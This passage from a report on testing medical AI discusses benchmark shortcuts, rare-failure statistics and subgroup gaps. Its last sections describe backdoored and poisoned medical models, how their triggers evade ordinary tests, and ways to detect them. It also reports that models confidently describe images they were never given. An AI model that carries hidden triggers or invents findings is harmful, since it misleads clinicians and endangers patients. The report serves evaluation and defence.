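All these models scored higher with the picture, so they get some information from it. But all except GPT-4o also scored far above chance without it. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is what a clinic would want. The two question sets are different, so we can't tell from the table whether GPT-5.6 depends on pictures more or less than GPT-5 did.

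One of the Polish questions shows how a model can do this. It presents a head scan and asks which of five statements about the patient's condition is false. Four describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, and the fifth describes the usual cause of a different kind of bleed. Someone with the relevant medical knowledge can pick the odd one out without looking at the scan. On a separate set of text-only questions from the same exams, GPT-5.6 chose the right option 43% of the time when it had only the options, without the question.

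Gu and colleagues found similar clues in the wrong options. They replaced all four wrong options in each of the 175 NEJM questions with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell from 38% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy with the picture rose to 91%, presumably because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays and trained a small language model that can't process images, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on the text alone. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it beat the leading image-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen 2.5 is unlikely to have already seen the test questions, because it came out a year before ReXVQA. The model had learned patterns in how the questions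 and options were written, which helped it on the test as the rulers did in the melanoma example.

More broadly, the researchers found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. Some of that is luck, because one of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that normally scores 70% on it could score about 50% by tossing a coin, which is about 70% of its usual accuracy.

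The models' willingness to answer without an image is also a safety problem, because a patient could receive a diagnosis based on no image if an upload failed in a clinic. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images that they had not supplied, the leading models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro often gave urgent diagnoses, such as a heart attack or melanoma, when it was repeatedly asked to diagnose nonexistent heart tracings and skin photographs.

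Surrounding information may also mislead a model that does have an image. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports on yes-or-no decisions by eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two versions of MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine.

### Changing the question

Another way to test whether a model understands a question is to make a change that shouldn't affect someone who understands it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to questions from MedQA with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions.

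On those 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues take these losses as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the case.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the new questions are also harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to reject every alternative, whereas in the original questions it only had to find the best one. The researchers didn't give the altered questions to doctors, whose scores might have dropped too. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for step-by-step reasoning, so newer reasoning models may well do better.

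Gu and colleagues tried smaller changes. When they shuffled the answer options of the 175 NEJM questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell from 38% to 32%. The difference is only ten questions, and GPT-5's accuracy with the picture rose, so this is weak evidence that it relies on the order of the options.

In a more informative test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They see the drop as evidence that the models rely on learned pairings of pictures and answers, although they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to interpret. But a model that ignored the picture, or had memorised the original answer, would have got almost all the altered questions wrong. A score of about 50% suggests that these models often follow the picture,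 though not reliably enough to diagnose from it alone.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports mixed results for four newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. All four did equally well at recognising which problems were urgent when the researchers changed how a case was told. But when the researchers introduced contradictions into 40 cases, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement in five of them, while the other three models still got those five right.

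Large differences between models also appear in mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the format of competition problems, and average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. A hospital therefore can't assume that a new model is robust just because a competitor of similar ability is.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of language models in general, added irrelevant text to questions and found that GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, even though individual answers flipped. If irrelevant text turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the average stays the same, but one patient in ten gets a different answer.

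### What the counter-measures can miss

New private cases are the best protection against contamination and overused test sets, because neither the model nor its developers have had access to them. But they don't protect against shortcuts if they come from the same source as the training data. ReXVQA's held-out questions had the same patterns as its public ones, which is why a model that was not given the X-rays did so well on them.

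Cases from a different source are a better test, but they may share the shortcut, as with chest drains. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patient positioning in both of their COVID-19 datasets, so shortcuts may also explain some of the models' performance on external data. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

Altered cases can show that a particular feature affects the output, as the swapped markers did, but someone has to suspect the feature first. A developer who digitally removes every ruler and finds no change in the score has ruled out rulers, but the model could still be relying on the lighting or on ink that a surgeon drew around the mole. DeGrave describes a skin cancer tool on the European market that relied partly on such ink. Researchers discovered this by comparing the tool's output before and after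 they marked the skin.

Removing the image shows whether a model needs the picture, but not which part of the picture it uses. The COVID-19 models had only the X-ray as input, so they would have passed this test while relying on markers in the image. Telling a model that the image is missing can also make the test underestimate how many questions the model can answer from the text. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left out the image without comment.

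Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without its image. In a benchmark about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text, so it favours those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is worse than chance at reading microscope images.

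The filter also deletes many questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the filtered scores only to compare the models with one another.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. In the COVID-19 study, the maps highlighted markers and image edges as well as the lungs, and the researchers then tested the markers by swapping them. But a map doesn't identify which feature of a highlighted area the model responded to. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may have detected disease or an unusually sharp image. Each map also explains only one image, and DeGrave points out that some developers of COVID-19 tools published just one to three maps. A developer who checks so few could easily miss a shortcut that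 matters in a tenth of cases.

Researchers can also check the database itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive cases from negative ones, a diagnostic model could do the same. The networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. That result is encouraging, but it covers only the shortcuts the researchers thought to look for.

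## How many cases does it take to find a rare failure?

Even if a test set has correct recorded diagnoses, patients who resemble future ones, and no shortcuts, a rare but dangerous failure can go unnoticed. The set may include few or none of the cases in which the tool goes wrong. The rarer the failure a tester wants to rule out, the more cases they need, and the number grows quickly.

### The rule of three

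Let *p* be the probability that a tool fails on any one case, and suppose that the cases are independent. The probability that the tool gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. The upper bound is therefore the value at which a clean run has a probability of 5%:

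(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a tool handles 300 cases without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. The same rule gives the number of cases needed to support a claim about the failure rate. When the failure is a missed disease, only people who have the disease count as cases, so the tester has to screen many more people.

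| Miss rate to rule out | Ill people needed, with no misses | People screened at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |

The German PRAIM study of breast screening covered 463,094 women and found about 2,900 cancers, roughly a tenth of the number needed for the third row.

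These figures are minimums. With one miss, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 47,000 ill people to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. A tool that meets the limit could also easily fail the test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a miss. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 134,000. A sensible developer would therefore plan a larger study that allows for a few misses.

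The rule is more useful for specific, serious failures, such as clearing a scan with a tumour that any radiologist would have seen, than for missed cases overall. A limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't seem unreasonable for such failures, but nobody expects a diagnostic tool to miss so few of all the people with a disease. IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 in its trial and still passed.

The calculation also requires independent cases. Experiments on surgical videos in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that ignoring how the data are grouped can understate uncertainty. Suppose a tool makes no mistakes on 30,000 video frames, but the frames come from only 30 operations. If the tester worries about failures caused by a patient's unusual anatomy, the relevant number of cases is closer to 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about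 10% instead of 0.01%.

Wrong labels also make rare failures harder to measure. If 1% of the 30,000 people recorded as ill in the database are actually healthy, a perfect tool will clear all 300 of them and appear to have missed them. Someone would have to re-examine all 300 before claiming a miss rate of 1 in 10,000. Measuring very low failure rates therefore requires a reference standard much more accurate than most of those in use.

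### How an average hides a subgroup

Suppose that 200 people in a test set have a disease and four of them have an unusual subtype. The tool misses all four but catches 190 of the other 196, or 97%. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so nobody could tell from that figure that the tool missed every case of the subtype. Even someone reviewing the ten misses might not notice that four were alike unless the database recorded the subtype.

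A rarer subtype may not appear in the test set at all. If it makes up a share *q* of all cases of the disease, the probability that a random sample of *n* ill people contains no examples is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a subtype that makes up 0.5% of cases and a sample of 200, this is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 600 ill people to be 95% sure of including at least one example.

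To show with 95% confidence that the tool catches more than 80% of a subtype, the tester needs at least 14 examples and no misses, because a tool that catches 80% would have just under a 5% chance of catching all 14 (0.8¹⁴). Collecting 14 examples of this subtype would take about 2,800 ill people, which means screening about 280,000 people if 1% of them have the disease. Most validation studies are far smaller.

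Averages can also hide poor performance within a single patient's data. In an example from Reinke and colleagues, software outlines the instruments in a video of bowel surgery. It scores much lower in the two most important and complex phases of the operation than its average over all frames.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for gaps of this kind in real models. Their term "hidden stratification" means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases, which may affect how well a model performs. A "lung cancer" label, for instance, covers tumours that look quite different from one another. They also point out that serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so a model's average performance may hide poor results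 on the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

| Task | Measure | Overall | Weaker subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 90.0% for subtle fractures |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 91.1% for cervical fractures |
| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.77 without a chest drain |
| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.76 for worn joints |

The hip-fracture model had an excellent overall AUROC of 0.994 and caught every moderately displaced fracture, but a doctor would probably notice most of those without help. Software is more useful for subtle fractures, and the model missed about one in ten of them. Cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, made up only 13% of the 643 fractures but accounted for about seven of the twelve misses. Both gaps were statistically significant, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the subgroups are small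 (only 38 fractures were subtle).

The chest-drain shortcut matters because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. In the ChestX-ray14 test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients under treatment. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The gap for worn joints is nearly as large, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter clinically, because worn joints are rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

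The team found these gaps in different ways. For hips and limbs, a radiologist labelled the subtypes and the team calculated a result for each. For collapsed lungs, a radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team also tried a less laborious method, in which software clusters images by the model's internal features and then compares error rates between clusters. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For the limb X-rays, the clusters barely differed in the subtypes they contained.

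Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, later used a more developed version of the clustering method and found large gaps between groups. They trained one model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another to detect malignant skin lesions. Software then sorted the test images into 15 groups, using the images' appearance and the model's outputs but no patient records. For the X-rays, most groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but some were consistently below 60%. A standard subgroup analysis would have missed this, because dividing the X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, produced no group with accuracy that low.

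For skin lesions, they found a group of 738 images on which the model was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms rather than missed cancers. The method groups images partly by the model's output, so this group may consist mostly of lesions the model flagged, and when a disease is this rare, most flags are false alarms. The X-rays come from CheXpert, whose labels are often wrong, so some of the low-scoring X-ray groups may contain bad labels as well as bad predictions. The study supports the claim that comparing groups by recorded attributes can miss large gaps in performance, but it doesn't show how many of those gaps would harm patients.

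Researchers still have no reliable way to find every hidden subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always correspond to the patient information that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a paradox in clustering. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, such as differences in how a hospital took them. If one of those differences causes errors, the network's internal features may not separate the affected images from the others, and then the clusters won't either.

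### What engineers concluded about aircraft software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system. If a system just met a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

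Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 71 times the new estimate. Engineers find and remove the common faults early. The rare ones that remain take longer to find, and fixing each one lowers the overall failure rate less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

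Both papers concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low for complex software. Whether that conclusion applies to diagnostic tools depends first on how low a failure rate they need. Medicine usually tolerates much higher rates than aviation. In the Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists reading without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers, so a tool that missed a fifth could still be an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine may reduce risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. A few hundred patients with cancer are enough to show that a tool misses well under a quarter of cancers, so the papers' conclusion doesn't apply to average accuracy.

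Diagnostic tools are also quicker to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish even very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A diagnostic tool is a bit like this. If it takes one second per scan, a single computer could get through 3 million scans in about 35 days.

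However, someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the program. An engineer may be able to calculate the correct output for a flight computer, but confirming the reading of a mammogram may take a biopsy or several years of follow-up. For most diseases, the need to confirm each answer is the main limit on the size of a test.

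Littlewood and Strigini also require test cases that are statistically representative of real use, and warn that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another. Testing a diagnostic tool on 30,000 cases without a failure at one hospital therefore mainly supports a claim about that hospital. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the tester needs another long run without failures before trusting the repaired program. Retraining a diagnostic tool could likewise change its behaviour on any case. If a developer retrains it every year, the tester would need 30,000 new ill patients each year, or an argument for why the old results still apply.

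A milder form of the 1993 conclusion therefore seems right for rare and serious failures. Suppose a tool reads 10 million scans a year and makes a fatal mistake on 1 in 100,000. It would kill about 100 people a year, yet a study of 10,000 scans would have a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. Testing could in principle detect this failure rate, but only with a study far larger than any developer normally runs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly concluded that engineers can quantify the reliability of software in general in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

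### Dangerous diagnoses that language models leave out

A language model that suggests diagnoses can score well while ignoring rare dangers. Suppose 1% of patients with a certain kind of headache have bleeding in the brain. A model that never mentions bleeding could still name the right diagnosis for the other 99%. But a good doctor would at least consider bleeding, because missing it is so dangerous.

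Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, measured how often models mention such conditions. They took 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. For each question, three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) listed the plausible diagnoses, the most likely ones, and the dangerous ones that a clinician would want to rule out. A diagnosis stayed on a list only if at least two of the three models included it. Li and colleagues then gave the questions to five other models and calculated the share of the listed diagnoses that each mentioned. They also rewrote every question as a short, neutral case summary and repeated the test.

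| | Likely diagnoses mentioned | Dangerous diagnoses mentioned | Diagnoses per answer | Dangerous diagnoses mentioned after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64% | 33% | 4.5 | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 44% | 7.5 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 34% | 4.6 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 66% | 33% | 4.6 | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 27% | 4.7 | 25% |
| Physicians' replies | 41% | 17% | 2.2 | – |

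All five models left out more than half of the dangerous diagnoses. The physicians who originally answered the patients mentioned even fewer, so these figures don't show that the models are worse than doctors. A physician may consider a condition and dismiss it without writing it down, but a patient who reads a model's answer sees only the diagnoses it lists.

Rewriting the questions lowered the coverage of dangerous diagnoses for every model, probably in part because each rewritten question ended by asking for the single most likely diagnosis, which invites a shorter list. The drop still matters in practice, because a nurse who types in a tidy summary and asks for the most likely cause may get fewer warnings than a worried patient would.

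One remedy is to instruct the models to include dangerous possibilities. When Li and colleagues tried this, the models mentioned more of them, but their lists also became much longer. GPT-4.1-mini's average list on the rewritten questions grew from 3.8 diagnoses to 8.4. Lowering the threshold on a scan reader has a similar effect. Li and colleagues judged the longer lists substantially less useful and left the instruction out of their main tests.

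The percentages are approximate because AI models wrote the reference lists. Two clinicians checked the lists for 50 questions and agreed that ten of them were missing at least one dangerous diagnosis. If the tested models tend to overlook the same conditions, their true coverage is lower than the table suggests. But the software that matched the models' answers to the lists was strict about near-synonyms, which would make coverage look too low. Most of the tested models are also small, cheap versions, and stronger ones may do better. The study also does not establish what was wrong with each patient, so it cannot be used to determine how many of these omissions would have led to harm.

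### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

The rule of three is also useful for checking advertised error rates. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. The software doesn't make diagnoses, but doctors may rely on its summaries to make them. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces had advertised rates of hallucination (incorrect or misleading output) below 0.001% for "critical" cases and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same limit. The attorney general's office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

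Pieces denies any wrongdoing. In a statement to the trade press, which appears in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company says it reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also says that the agreement covers only how it reported that rate and does not mention the safety of its products, and that the industry has no standard way to classify such errors by severity. The agreement includes no financial penalty, but for five years Pieces has to disclose what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculated them, and tell customers about known risks. Neither the company's statement nor the agreement establishes whether the advertised rate was correct.

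By the rule of three, to support a claim of fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If they found one, they would need to check about 470,000 in total. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had enough to sample, but checking them would be hard. If a clinician takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers notice only half of the severe hallucinations, they need to check twice as many summaries. A company could use another AI model to check the summaries, but then it would need to know how often that model misses an error.

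The result also depends on what counts as one output. If the company counts sentences and each summary has 20, checking 300,000 sentences would require only 15,000 summaries, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 sentences would mean that about 1 summary in 5,000 contains a severe error. The definition of "severe" could change the rate just as much. Hospitals can't interpret such a rate without knowing both definitions, so the disclosure terms seem sensible.

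### Adding rare cases on purpose

The calculations so far apply when testers take cases as they come, but testers can also seek out rare ones. A developer worried about a subtype that makes up 0.5% of disease can collect 300 examples of it from many hospitals. If the tool catches all 300, its miss rate on that subtype is probably below 1%. Finding 300 examples by ordinary sampling would take about 60,000 people with the disease, or 6 million people screened at 1% prevalence. This kind of enrichment is often the only practical way to test for a rare danger that someone has already identified.

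When a test set is enriched with rare cases, its overall score no longer estimates performance in use. Suppose a test set has 150 ordinary cases and 50 of the rare subtype, and the tool catches 97% of the ordinary cases and none of the rare ones. Its sensitivity is about 73% on this set, but would be about 96.5% in a clinic where the subtype makes up 0.5% of disease. A statistician can convert one figure into the other, but only with an outside estimate of how common the subtype is, because the developer chose the proportions in the test set.

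A similar problem affects tools that report a probability. Chen and colleagues point out that developers may build a model on data in which half the people are ill, and that its probabilities then need adjusting for a population where the disease is rarer. For example, if such a model gives a patient an 80% chance of disease, the odds are 4 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

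Enriched cases may also be easier to detect than the ones a clinic will see, because doctors had to recognise a case before anyone could add it to a collection. A tool could catch all 300 collected examples and still miss vague early cases.

The more basic limit is that someone has to think of the subtype first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that if a list of subtypes labelled in advance leaves out an important one, the test offers no protection against failures on it. New treatments and diseases can also make a good list out of date. Looking through a tool's mistakes, or clustering them, can turn up subtypes that nobody had listed, as it did with the chest drains. But this works only if the test set contains enough cases of the subtype, and a set of 200 ill people often contains none.

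It therefore makes sense to measure average performance on a representative sample, test for known dangers with enriched sets, and report the two results separately. To find failures that nobody has thought of, testers still need the very large number of cases that the rule of three gives. Even that number is enough only if failures turn up by chance, which isn't true of a fault that someone planted to stay hidden during testing.

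## Would the check reveal a fault that someone planted or hid?

The rule of three assumes that a test case is as likely to expose a failure as a future patient is. That is reasonable for accidental faults but not for a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Whoever plants a backdoor can choose a signal that ordinary cases don't contain, so the tool behaves normally throughout the test.

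A test of 3,000 cases has about a 95% chance of revealing an accidental fault that affects 1 case in 1,000. But no number of test cases will reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the signal that triggers it.

A good score therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether the tool has a backdoor. By Bayes' rule:

Odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before the test × P(score if backdoored) / P(score if clean)

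If the backdoor leaves ordinary answers unchanged, the tool is equally likely to pass the test with or without it. Someone who put the odds of a backdoor at 1 to 1,000 before the test should therefore still put them at 1 to 1,000 after the tool passes.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows how little a backdoor can change the score. Tamang planted a backdoor in small networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, then tested them on ordinary images and on images containing the signal that triggers it. Each row below gives the average for five networks.

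| Training images poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary images | Chosen error when the signal is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 75.6% | 100% |

In the second and third rows, accuracy on ordinary images is within half a percentage point of the clean networks', but the signal produced the planted error almost every time. The drop in the last row comes mostly from one network that scored 46.8%, for reasons Tamang couldn't determine. The other four averaged 82.8%. The images were only 28 pixels across, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial tools.

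Ordinary testing can reveal a crude backdoor if its signal resembles something that occurs naturally. *StealthMark* (2026), which describes a way to mark the ownership of medical imaging models, reports that ordinary image artefacts set off one simple planted behaviour more than 40% of the time. A tester would probably notice errors that frequent. But a careful attacker would try the backdoor on ordinary images first and change the signal if those images triggered it too often.

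### What medical benchmarks showed for corrupted models

An attacker can also corrupt a language model without a secret signal, by deliberately altering its training data so that the model errs in a chosen way. This is called data poisoning. Alber and others published the main medical study of it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US patient-safety agency.

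*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard medical benchmarks did not change. An individual doctor would be unlikely to notice an increase that small, but it could affect many patients if millions of people used the model. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the data-corruption research, told NYU Langone that language models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified training data.

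Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tampered with GPT-4o, a commercial model, by training it further on answers to real patient notes. For each of three tasks, they trained one version on normal answers and another on harmful ones, which discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or called for unnecessary tests.

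On the targeted tasks, the clean version recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients and the poisoned version for 20.4%. Poisoning raised recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 60.2% and of MRI scans from 45.5% to 97.0%. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on three standard sets of medical questions.

| Targeted task | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
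|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drug combinations | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

The model poisoned to recommend too many tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they describe the poisoned and clean models as performing similarly overall. The poisoned vaccination model scored 3.7 points lower than its clean counterpart on MedMCQA, and the poisoned drug model scored 6.5 points lower on PubMedQA. Given the published standard errors, chance is unlikely to explain either drop.

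Even so, a hospital would have struggled to notice these drops, because it wouldn't have a clean version of the same model to compare against. The three clean models' PubMedQA scores ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%, so the poisoned drug model's 61.2% would not have looked suspicious.

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues had earlier changed models directly instead of corrupting their training data. By altering about 1.1% of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), they could insert a chosen false medical claim. They tried this with 1,025 such claims, and a standard measure of the model's general language ability did not change. In a separate test, they inserted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the altered model's answers differed from the original's 36%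 of the time. A test that covers the altered facts can therefore detect this kind of tampering, but only the attacker knows which facts those are.

The same applies to the tampered GPT-4o. It gave its harmful advice on ordinary patient notes, so a tester who asked it about vaccination for a few dozen patients would have seen the problem immediately. These results are good evidence that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model handles subjects outside the benchmark. A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to find, because a tester who asks about the right subject without the trigger will get normal answers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article on how hospitals should manage these models, concludes that benchmark performance can't serve as the primary safety signal.

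### Looking for the fault directly

A good score is no evidence against a backdoor, so a tester has to look for traces of one in the training data, the tool's answers or the model itself. The tester's options depend on what the developer is willing to share.

Tamang's study mainly tested ways to screen training data. The more successful one uses a network's activations, the values the network computes internally while processing an image. Poisoned images tend to produce different activations from clean images with the same label, so the software divides the images under each label into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group if it is unusually small.

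On the chest X-rays, the method caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every level of poisoning. When none of the 4,708 training images were poisoned, it raised no false alarms in any of five runs. It was less reliable on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It caught 92% of the poisoned images when they made up 1% of the data and 96% when they made up 5%. At 10% it caught none, although the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. This was probably because half the images under the affected label were then poisoned, so neither group was small enough for the method to flag. On clean photographs, it raised no false alarms in three of five runs but wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two.

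This kind of screening requires the model and its entire training set, so in practice the developer would usually have to do it. Tamang also didn't test it against attackers who were trying to avoid detection. Even the developer may have trouble screening a large language model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models that AI developers rely on. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran the multi-year programme on backdoors that their report covers.

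Checking a tool's answers requires much less access. Alber and others compared the medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database that records relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. They flagged any statement that the graph didn't support. According to Artsi and colleagues, the check caught 91.9% of harmful output, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

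The second figure is a positive predictive value, so it would fall if harmful answers were rarer in use than in the test. If half the test answers were harmful, the check must have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a model's answers were harmful in use, about 96% of the flags would be false alarms, and doctors might soon start to ignore them.

A knowledge graph also can't expose every kind of harmful answer. It would probably catch a false claim that a drug treats a disease. But it offers no obvious way to catch a model that leaves out a dangerous diagnosis, since every statement in the answer may be true. It wouldn't help with an image reader that wrongly reports a scan as clear, either.

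The remaining methods examine the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. These models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training text. It then searches that text for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output. Finally, it tries the most suspicious phrases to see if the model's behaviour changes.

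The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner requires the model files, but not the training data or the signal that triggers the backdoor.

This scanner is designed mainly for backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose signal was a general theme, an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts the model produced related to the theme. A medical backdoor could presumably respond to a theme too, such as a type of patient, and the scanner might well miss it.

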